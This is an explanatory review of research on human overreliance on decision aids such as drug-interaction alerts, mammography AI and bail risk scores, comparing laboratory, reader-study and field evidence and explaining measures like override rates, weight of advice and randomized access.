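# Do laboratory findings on overreliance predict how people use deployed AI decision aids?

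## What is overreliance, and when does a laboratory result count as a prediction?

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a warning, a score, a finding or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include hospital software that warns doctors about harmful drug interactions, AI systems that mark suspicious areas on mammograms, and risk scores that judges read before deciding on bail. Much of the research on these aids concerns overreliance, which means following an aid when the person would have done better not to. Most of what researchers know about overreliance comes from experiments, which don't by themselves establish whether people behave the same way when the aid is part of their job.

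It is hard to tell whether laboratory findings predict use in practice, because laboratory and field studies can measure different things. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted wrong AI suggestions in a set of mammograms. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of those images correctly, compared with 82.3% of the images where the suggestion was right. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) gives a pooled estimate that hospital doctors reject 79.8% of the drug-interaction alerts they see. Both results could be true of the same doctor, because the 45.5% covers only cases where the aid was wrong, while the 79.8% covers good and bad alerts together.

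### The basic terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. A nurse can distrust an aid and follow it anyway because the ward is busy. Underreliance is the opposite failure, in which people reject or discount an aid when following it would have been better.

Researchers measure overreliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten counted anyone who ended up with the aid's wrong answer as overreliant. Another ten used a stricter rule, looking only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. If a doctor misreads a scan, sees the aid make the same mistake, and keeps the wrong answer, the first rule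 counts this as overreliance, but the stricter rule excludes it because the doctor had already given that answer. The stricter rule is closer to the definition above, though it can miss cases where the doctor would have looked again if the aid had not agreed.

Automation bias is one possible cause of overreliance. The standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring). People let the aid's output replace their own search for and weighing of evidence, which can lead to two kinds of error. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because the aid marked a harmless spot makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the aid left it unmarked makes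 an omission error. Radiologists also miss tumours without any aid, so we can't tell from a miss alone whether the absence of a mark contributed to it.

Research on alarms uses a related pair of terms. Compliance is acting when the aid gives an alert, and reliance, in a narrow sense, is not acting when the aid is silent. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms damage only compliance and missed problems damage only reliance. In the experiment, 32 students steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no aid, and a second had a perfect one. A third had an aid that raised a false alarm on 32 of 40 normal trials, and a fourth had one that stayed silent on 32 of 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

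Students whose aid gave false alarms went along with only 35% of them, so most of the students were checking. Their steering also suffered while the aid was silent, which suggests that they had stopped trusting its silence too and kept looking at the gauge. They were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. Students with the other faulty aid caught nearly all the failures it missed. Neither result looks much like blind faith, so laboratories can produce scepticism too, at least when people expect errors and meet them constantly.

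### Two common measures and what they leave out

In a typical experiment a person gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. For choices between fixed options, researchers often report the switch rate. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines it as the fraction of cases in which the person changes to the AI's answer, counting only cases where the first answer differs from the AI's.

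For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 40 coats, a forecasting program recommends ordering for 60, and the manager settles on 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the manager ignored the program and a weight of 1 means full adoption. (If the program had also said 40, the formula would divide by zero, so cases of initial agreement drop out.)

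The 0.5 does not show whether the manager overrelied, because that depends on how many coats customers buy. If they buy 50, the manager gave the advice exactly the right weight. If they buy 40, the program pulled the manager away from a correct estimate, which is overreliance. If they buy 60, the manager should have adopted the program's estimate in full but moved only halfway, which is underreliance. The switch rate has the same limitation. Someone who switches in 10 of 20 disagreements may have switched in exactly the 10 where the AI was right, or exactly the 10 where it was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* therefore also measures how often people switch when the AI is wrong and how often they fail to switch when it is right. Both measures require the researcher to know the right answer.

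Even a score that takes correctness into account can mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Participants relied appropriately, by following correct advice or overriding wrong advice, on 61.8% of trials with the plainest display and 66.9% with the richest. The score rose because they followed the AI more often, which helps when the AI is usually right, and not because they had become better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI were wrong more often than right, the same change in behaviour would do harm. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation. It mathematically separates the loss from following too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

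Reliance is also harder to measure in workplaces, because often nobody records what a person would have answered before seeing the AI's advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, notes that people may start by consulting an AI, which leaves no initial decision to compare with the final one. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the two-step procedure. This makes reliance measurable, but it also makes people think before they see the advice, which many deployed aids don't require.

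### From written cases to routine records

The evidence on decision aids runs from imagined cases to ordinary work.

| Kind of evidence | What people do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette study | Judge written or simulated cases that have no real consequences | Researchers can change one detail at a time and question many people cheaply |
| Laboratory task | Carry out a task with an aid, often for a small bonus | Actual behaviour in place of stated intentions |
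| Simulator | Operate a realistic mock-up of a job | Time pressure and several tasks at once |
| Reader study | Clinicians interpret a prepared set of past images outside patient care | Professional skill, applied to real cases with a known diagnosis |
| Randomized deployment | Do their ordinary work, while chance decides who has the aid | Real consequences, with a fair comparison group |
| Routine logs | Do their ordinary work, while software records their responses | Large numbers, long periods and behaviour that no researcher staged |

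Each step down the table also reduces researchers' control. In a laboratory, they can choose when the aid is wrong. They can hardly plant a false diagnosis in a real patient's care, so in the field they must wait for the aid to err and then detect the error. Routine logs also lack random assignment. If the doctors who override most alerts also have the healthiest patients, researchers cannot tell from the log alone which fact explains the other.

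Most studies of appropriate reliance belong near the top of the table. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, and in seven of them the AI was simulated.

### Four things a laboratory result may predict

People who ask whether a finding "holds up" outside the laboratory may mean any of four things. The weakest claim is that the effect has the same direction. If wrong advice makes people less accurate in an experiment, it should also make them less accurate at work. A stronger claim is that the effect is also about the same size, so a drop of 20 percentage points in the laboratory should be a drop of about 20 points at work. This is less likely to hold, because the size of an effect depends on the experimenter's choices, such as how hard the cases were and how obvious the errors were.

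A result can also predict how conditions rank. Dixon and colleagues found that people detected failures less well with an aid prone to false alarms than with one prone to misses. A designer choosing between two alarm settings needs only this ranking to hold in deployment, which it may do even if all the measured values change. Finally, a result may predict which people an aid affects most, for instance that novices follow wrong advice more readily than experts. An experiment that recruits only students provides little evidence about this.

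Some of the four can carry over from the laboratory to the field without the others. An effect might keep its direction but shrink to a tenth of its size, or keep its average size but affect different people. So a laboratory result counts as a prediction only once someone has said which of the four should carry over, and to what sort of worker and aid, precisely enough that field data could prove the claim wrong. Many experiments are meant only to test a theory or to show that an error can happen at all, and a low rate of the same error in a hospital does not refute them.

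### How well laboratories have predicted the field

Psychology has general evidence on whether laboratory effects match field effects, but it is not specific to decision aids. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, collected 217 comparisons between laboratory and field effects from 82 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones). With one outlier excluded, the laboratory and field effects correlated at r = .71, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so topics with large effects in the laboratory tended to have large effects outside it.

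The correlation varied widely by subfield. It was .89 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and .53 in social psychology. Without the workplace studies, the overall correlation fell to .55. Of 215 laboratory effects, 30 (14%) reversed direction in the field, including 21 of 80 in social psychology but only 2 of 71 in workplace psychology. Mitchell found reversals for 22.7% of small laboratory effects but only 2.6% of large ones.

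These figures are mainly evidence about direction, and laboratory results predict the size of effects less well than the correlation suggests. The mean difference between laboratory and field effects was only .01, but the standard deviation of the differences was .18, slightly more than the average effect of .17. The mean was small because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out across topics, so it does not show how far off a single finding might be. The correlation also compares whole research topics, so it does not show whether the better of two interfaces in an experiment stays better at work, or whether the same people remain the most affected.

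Research on overreliance is about work, which favours the optimistic figure. But Mitchell, in comments for the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, suggested that workplace psychologists may do well because they try to bring the field into the laboratory, and experiments in which crowd workers take advice from a simulated AI do not obviously do that. Mitchell's breakdown also has no subfield for human factors, the discipline that studies people working with machines. Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, found a similar correlation (0.73) in recent social science, but cautioned that selection may distort it, because researchers come to make such comparisons haphazardly. Mitchell advised judging external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting".

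The economist John List offers a way to do this. List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, splits the difference between a laboratory effect and the effect in one real setting into four gaps:

laboratory effect − field effect = population gap + environment gap + scrutiny gap + participation gap

The population gap arises when a study tests students instead of radiologists, and the environment gap arises when it uses an invented task instead of work in a clinic. The scrutiny gap arises because people who know that a researcher is watching may act differently, and the participation gap arises because volunteers differ from people who decline. Recruiting professionals closes only the population gap, so a reader study with experienced radiologists still has the other three.

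The environment gap can be large even for experts. List describes auction experiments on the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. Professional bidders avoided it when the experiment resembled the auctions they knew, but not when the format was unfamiliar. Likewise, a radiologist who has learned where a familiar aid makes mistakes might trust an unfamiliar one too much, and the experiment would then exaggerate overreliance. Scrutiny could have the opposite effect if people check more carefully for a researcher than they do at the end of a long shift. The gaps in the equation can have opposite signs and offset each other, so a laboratory figure may be close to the field figure by luck.

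List does not conclude that researchers should abandon the laboratory. There they can make sure that participants do not influence one another, that everyone receives the assigned treatment, and that no outcome goes missing. At work, colleagues talk about the aid, some ignore the instructions for using it, and patients move away before anyone learns the diagnosis. Researchers studying overreliance in the laboratory also know when the advice was wrong. The laboratory is the better place to find out whether and how an aid's error can cause a person's error, but only field studies can show how often this happens in practice.

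Field results do not automatically apply to other settings either. List gives the example of a retailer whose 2026 experiment on Atlanta customers produces the right answer for them but does not establish what Phoenix customers will do in 2030. Similarly, a hospital's override log describes only one staff using one version of one aid.

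## What do laboratory and vignette studies say people will do?

The laboratory literature on decision aids spans several decades and disciplines, and it does not give a single forecast. Much of it does reduce to seven claims that field data could contradict:

1. People follow wrong advice. When the aid is wrong, they do worse than they would have done without it.
2. People miss what the aid does not flag. They overlook more of these problems than people who work with no aid.
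3. Monitoring weakens when an aid is steadily reliable. People catch fewer of its failures than they would if its performance went up and down.
4. Trust falls after a visible error. People who have watched the aid make a mistake use it less, even if it is still more accurate than they are.
5. Novices defer to the aid more than experts do.
6. Workload and time pressure increase deference, so people should catch fewer of the aid's errors on a busy shift than on a quiet one.
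7. Deference falls when people have to commit to a judgement before they see the advice.

These claims can't all be true in their strongest form, because people who abandon an aid after seeing it err won't go on following its wrong advice for long. The evidence is weakest for the claim about novices.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

The claims about wrong advice and unflagged problems draw heavily on an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, half with an aid and half with instruments alone.

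In the experiment described in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight flights, 100 events on the gauges and map required a button press. For the aided students, a computer announced the events and told them what to do. It was right about 88 events, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

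Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not flag (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The result on missed events is firmer because both groups faced the same events. The 65% has no comparison group because the unaided students received no instructions.

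The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, which suggests that their errors did not come from overrating it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. The aided group still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. An aid can therefore create new errors while reducing the total, and an employer who tracked only overall accuracy would not notice the new ones.

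In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students that they must check. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them in advance followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the explanation did not reduce missed events.

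### Steady reliability and divided attention

The students in Skitka's cockpit also had a joystick to handle, and such competing work matters a great deal. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. They had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant rate were substantially worse than the others at noticing the routine's failures.

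In a companion experiment where monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. Together, the two experiments support the claims about steady reliability and workload, and suggest that the effect of steady reliability depends on workload.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version with 24 adults in more detail. Each 10-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the routine caught 14 at its high setting and nine at its low one. After the fourth block, people whose routine alternated between the settings were detecting more than 80% of its failures, while the detection rate of those with a constant routine stayed low. Whether the constant setting was high or low made no significant difference. This suggests that people stop watching an aid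 because it is predictable, even if it isn't very good, though a study of 24 people split among four groups can't establish that the level never matters. When the researchers then switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the alternating group.

Two features of this experiment limit how well its results predict behavior in a workplace. The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so participants neglected the routine partly because they were following instructions, although they were told to supervise it too. The routine also failed at least twice every 10 minutes. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also be a problem with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable, but the researchers did not test anything near that range.

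The students in Dixon and colleagues' study caught nearly all the failures that their aid missed, an apparent counterexample to overreliance. But they had little reason to stop watching the gauge, because the aid missed most failures and they knew in advance to expect this.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed findings like these in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and reported that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The last conclusion is a little too pessimistic as a summary of Skitka's results, in which the right explanation cut commission errors by about a third.

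### Aversion and appreciation

Other studies tested whether people would choose to use an algorithm at all, and often found that they wouldn't. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real past students had done. Before the main task, one group saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model alongside the true results, a second made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

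Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for 10 more students. The single choice covered all 10, and each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar. The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

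Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that, across six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They did so when making estimates about a picture and when forecasting how popular songs would be or who would be attracted to whom.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, because the tasks differed in several ways, including how much experience participants had with the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues accepted that people might trust an algorithm they had never seen in action, but predicted that they would turn against it after seeing it err. People may well favour a new aid at first and lose confidence in it as they discover its mistakes. If so, a study of an aid's first week and a study of its third year could reach opposite conclusions about the same staff. This change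 depends on users finding out about the mistakes, which isn't easy in many workplaces.

Whether people prefer an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another adviser's. Most professionals who use a decision aid face this choice, since they have their own opinion about the patient or the defendant. But attachment to one's own opinion can't fully explain aversion to algorithms, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found aversion when the alternative was an anonymous participant's forecasts.

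Dietvorst's participants also had to accept or reject the model for all 10 forecasts at once, whereas a doctor can follow one alert and dismiss the next. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The original all-or-nothing choice may therefore exaggerate how often people would reject an aid at work.

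Finally, in experiments by Logg and colleagues, professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which fits the claim that novices defer more. But relying less on the advice made the professionals less accurate. Experts' lower deference does not by itself show that they can tell when the aid is wrong.

### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest synthesis, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of the scores. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

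When the AI alone outperforms the person alone, the negative figure points to underreliance rather than overreliance. Someone who always followed the AI would match its score, so a person with AI can do worse than the AI alone only by overriding it wrongly more often than rightly.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* lets us follow the arithmetic. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so always following it would have meant relying on it appropriately 75% of the time. Participants overrode it on 30.5% of trials. On 20.8% of all trials they rejected correct advice, and on 9.7% they rejected wrong advice:

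75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9% appropriate reliance

Underreliance therefore explains why participants fell short of the AI, but overreliance was also common. The AI was wrong on 25% of trials, and participants followed it on about six in ten of those trials, or 15.3% of all trials. An experiment can produce both a high rate of overreliance and a net loss from underreliance.

Results also varied widely around the average. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In two tasks with the same set-up, the AI was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people working with the AI were right 69% of the time. At classifying birds, people alone reached 81%, and with the AI they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people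 who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The type of participant made no significant difference to the results, nor did explanations or displays of the AI's confidence.

*Beyond AI Advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do when they disagree with an AI, combining 10 datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Some were dermatologists judging skin lesions or doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies, while others judged deepfakes, news headlines or the likelihood of rearrest. In 21% of all cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and people adopted its answer in only 34% of these. In another 13%, the AI disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own answer in 80% of these. So in every 100 cases, people turned down a useful correction about 14 times and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one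 about three times.

This is far less overreliance than the six in ten above, partly because Berger's figure is based on the stricter counting rule and excludes cases where the person already agreed with the AI.

The 80% also reflects stubbornness as much as good judgement. Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. These tie-breakers sided against a wrong AI only 47% of the time, but with a correct one 71% of the time. People who had already given an answer were better protected from bad advice mainly because they resisted all advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, meaning interface features that make people think before accepting advice, among the measures that improved reliance in experiments. But making users commit to an answer first may lead them to reject more corrections even as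 it reduces commission errors.

A later meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How Explanations from XAI-Based Decision Support Affect Human Task Performance*, found that people performed better with AI that explains its output than with no support. The explanations themselves added little benefit beyond the AI's advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average.

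Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Human Learning Is Crucial for Boosting Human–AI Synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro's collection and found that participants usually had no chance to learn. The typical experiment was one session with no practice and a median of 30 trials, and participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 papers. Results tended to be better in those 10 (g = 0.12 against −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero and no study had randomly assigned feedback. When the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback, the human and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31).

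### Who took part and what they did

These experiments differ from a job in several ways, including the limited chance to learn. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants, but few participants were doing work they knew. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and about half of the papers acknowledged this kind of limitation. Another review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI Advice?* (2026), concludes that the field largely overlooks realistic decision-making.

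Ibrahim and colleagues note that studies of reliance on AI surged around 2020 and typically tested models that predict a label from a fixed set, so participants could simply accept or reject the prediction. Those models are fairly similar to software that marks mammograms or calculates risk scores, but less like a language model that drafts three pages of partly correct text.

Stakes are another difference. *High Trust in AI Leaves Individuals Vulnerable to Cognitive Surrender* (PsyPost) describes an experiment in which 450 people solved puzzles with an AI that sometimes gave faulty answers. Half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% in the other group. The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible. But if such a small change can double how often people reject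 faulty advice, there is little reason to expect any single laboratory percentage to hold in a hospital or a court.

### When is following wrong advice a mistake?

There is a deeper objection to some of this literature. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that an experiment can show bias only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. In their framework, a person must choose an action without knowing the true state of the world, such as whether a flight will be late. The best action is the one with the highest expected score:

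expected score of an action = sum over all possible states of (probability of the state, given the information) × (score for taking that action in that state)

To calculate this, participants need to know how the information relates to the truth, including how common each outcome is and how often the aid is right. They also need to know how the researcher will score them. If they don't, they have to guess what to aim for, and different people will guess differently.

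Hullman and colleagues use the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, carrying the umbrella loses one point, and getting soaked loses five. Leaving it at home has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, so taking it is the better choice. A researcher who judged that choice by the weather would still record an error on most days, because it would stay dry.

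One review of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions found that 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 (26%) had given participants a well-defined decision problem in even one condition.

The objection applies only partly to the older cockpit experiments. The students in Skitka's experiments knew that the gauges were always right, so anyone who saw a gauge contradict the aid had a clear best response. Missed events are harder to classify as mistakes, because watching the gauges takes attention away from the joystick, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each task counts.

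Hullman's argument undermines the inference that people who follow wrong advice are showing automation bias. Someone who follows every alert from an aid that is right 95% of the time will follow all of its wrong alerts too, but may still be making the best use of the information available. The argument doesn't undermine the observation that people follow wrong advice, which field data can test whether or not the behaviour is irrational.

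## How can overreliance be detected in a system that is in use?

Many deployed aids record how people respond to them. Hospital software, for example, may store the time of every alert, the patient it concerned, and whether the doctor accepted it. Identifying overreliance also requires knowing whether the aid was wrong and what the doctor would have decided without it, but these logs usually contain neither fact.

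The decision often prevents researchers from learning whether the aid was wrong. Suppose a judge sees a high risk score and sets cash bail. If the arrestee can't pay and stays in jail, nobody learns whether release would have led to a crime. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, discuss this as the selective labels problem, in which people's decisions determine which outcomes researchers see. Similarly, if a hospital team treats a patient after an alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false, or the treatment may have worked.

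Logs rarely record what a physician would have decided alone, because most aids display their output immediately. *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning*, a study of software that recommends antibiotics, reports that physicians' choices matched the software's in 87.8% of cases and treats this as accurate alignment. But the figure could be the same whether physicians accepted nearly every recommendation or ignored the recommendations and happened to favour the same drugs.

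### Two users with the same override rate

The override rate is often the easiest figure to get from a log, but it can't show whether people rely on an aid too much. Suppose an aid gives each of two doctors 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are true.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts followed (of 100) | 90 | 10 |
| False alerts followed (of 900) | 10 | 90 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
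| Share of false alerts followed | 1.1% | 10% |

User A follows nearly all the true alerts and very few of the false ones. User B follows one alert in ten whether it is true or false, so B's choices don't depend on the patient. A hospital that looked only at the override rate would treat the two alike.

Even the last row doesn't quite measure overreliance, because B might have ordered the same unnecessary tests without an alert, in which case the aid didn't cause the errors. The log also leaves out cases in which the aid gave no alert. If the aid missed another 50 patients with the same problem, and both doctors missed them too, the log would not show those omission errors.

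Comparing patients whose alerts were followed with those whose alerts were rejected doesn't solve the problem. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* describes a one-year hospital trial in which 2,906 admissions triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours, and 1.06% of them had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest. The researchers adjusted for possible differences between the groups, but staff had chosen which patients to respond to. If they responded more often on well-staffed wards, for example, that group might have done better even if the alerts were useless.

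### Why a careful user rejects most alerts at work

The override rate also depends on how often the alerts are correct, which can change greatly between an experiment and a workplace. An aid's sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that it flags, and its specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged. Together with prevalence, they determine the positive predictive value:

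positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The share of alerts that are correct is the rate of true alerts divided by the rate of all alerts. Suppose an aid has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In an experiment where half the cases have the condition, 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, of its alerts are correct. At work, where perhaps 1% of cases have the condition, the share is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. Out of 1,000 such cases, the aid flags nine of the 10 that have the condition and 99 of the 990 that don't.

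A well-calibrated user is someone whose confidence in an alert matches the chance that it is correct. This person would accept most alerts in the experiment and reject most of them at work, although neither the person nor the aid had changed. (Rejection isn't always the better choice at 8%. If missing a case is more than 11 times as bad as acting on a false alert, it makes sense to act on every alert that the user can't check.)

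Prevalence also changes how often an unflagged case has the condition. In the experiment one in ten does, compared with only about one in 890 at work. Someone who stops checking unflagged cases would therefore make many omission errors in the laboratory and very few on a ward. This comparison assumes that the aid's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, which they may not be if real cases are subtler than the ones researchers picked.

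Accurate aids in real settings can also give many false alarms when the condition they look for is rare. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested an AI that was right about 94% of possible findings on X-rays of dogs. Only 7% of the findings were present, so only 52% of its flags were correct. Edelson (2024) reports that up to 5% of hospital patients seriously deteriorate. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes a warning system in 21 hospitals that issues an alert when a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reaches 8%. A patient right at that threshold will probably not deteriorate in that time, so a nurse who notices this is not being careless.

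### Recording a judgement first

The most direct way to learn what people would have decided without the aid is to ask them before they see its output. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a reader study, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases and accepted its answer in 395 of these. Overall, they corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses.

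The first answers show that most of those 46 were not overreliance, although they look like it. In 33 of them, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct diagnosis, and the clinician changed it anyway. At most 13 could have come from following wrong advice.

Some deployed systems collect a first judgement as part of the work. In the German breast-screening study described in a later section, for example, one type of alert appears only after the radiologist has judged the images. Using first judgements to detect overreliance assumes that they match what people would have decided with no aid at all. This assumption fails if people make less effort because they know help is coming.

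Asking for a first judgement can also change the reliance being measured. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately and reported 71% of the findings it flagged. The other eight had to record their own answers first, and reported 65%. These eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, about 5% of those on which they disagreed with it. The ear clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 79% of disagreements, so the procedure doesn't always make people this reluctant to change their answers. But a hospital that asked for first judgements to measure overreliance might also reduce it, and would learn little about how its staff had behaved before.

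### Staggered rollouts

A hospital can introduce the aid one unit at a time without otherwise changing the work. The units still waiting for the aid show what staff decide without it. Stanford Hospital introduced an alert for patient deterioration in one general medical unit in January 2021, a second in May, and two more in October. A later section covers a rollout of software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

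This comparison assumes that the units would otherwise have changed in similar ways, and that the aid doesn't affect units that don't have it yet. The second assumption can easily fail. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for a staggered study in six units, notes that nurses spend most of the day in one unit while physicians visit many. A physician who picks up a habit from the alerts in one unit may carry it into a unit that doesn't have them yet, which would make the aid's effect look smaller than it is.

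### Randomized access

Researchers can also randomly choose the cases in which the person sees the aid's output. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) analysed early data from a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw the score in only some cases before deciding whether to require cash bail.

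Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the score's recommendations, both in cases where the judge saw the score and in cases where it was hidden. The judge agreed with the score in 75.5% of cases when it was shown and 69.9% when it was hidden. Showing the score therefore increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, which suggests much less reliance than the 75.5% agreement rate would on its own.

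Randomization also partly solves the selective labels problem. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the score, a judge releases 700 people without bail and 140 of them commit a crime. In 1,000 cases with the score, the judge releases 680 and 130 commit a crime, so the score has prevented 10 mistaken releases. Mistaken demands for bail can't be counted directly, because nobody knows what those people would have done if released. But because cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of harmless people, H. Without the score, the judge released 560 harmless people and mistakenly demanded bail from H − 560. With it, the judge released 550 and mistakenly demanded bail from H − 550. Whatever H is, the score added 10 mistaken demands for bail, which cancel out the 10 mistaken releases it prevented.

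Researchers can therefore find out whether an aid changed the error rate without knowing the error rate. In the real trial, showing the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The method assumes that the score affects arrestees only through the judge's decision, so it could fail if a judge told an arrestee about the score and this changed the arrestee's behavior.

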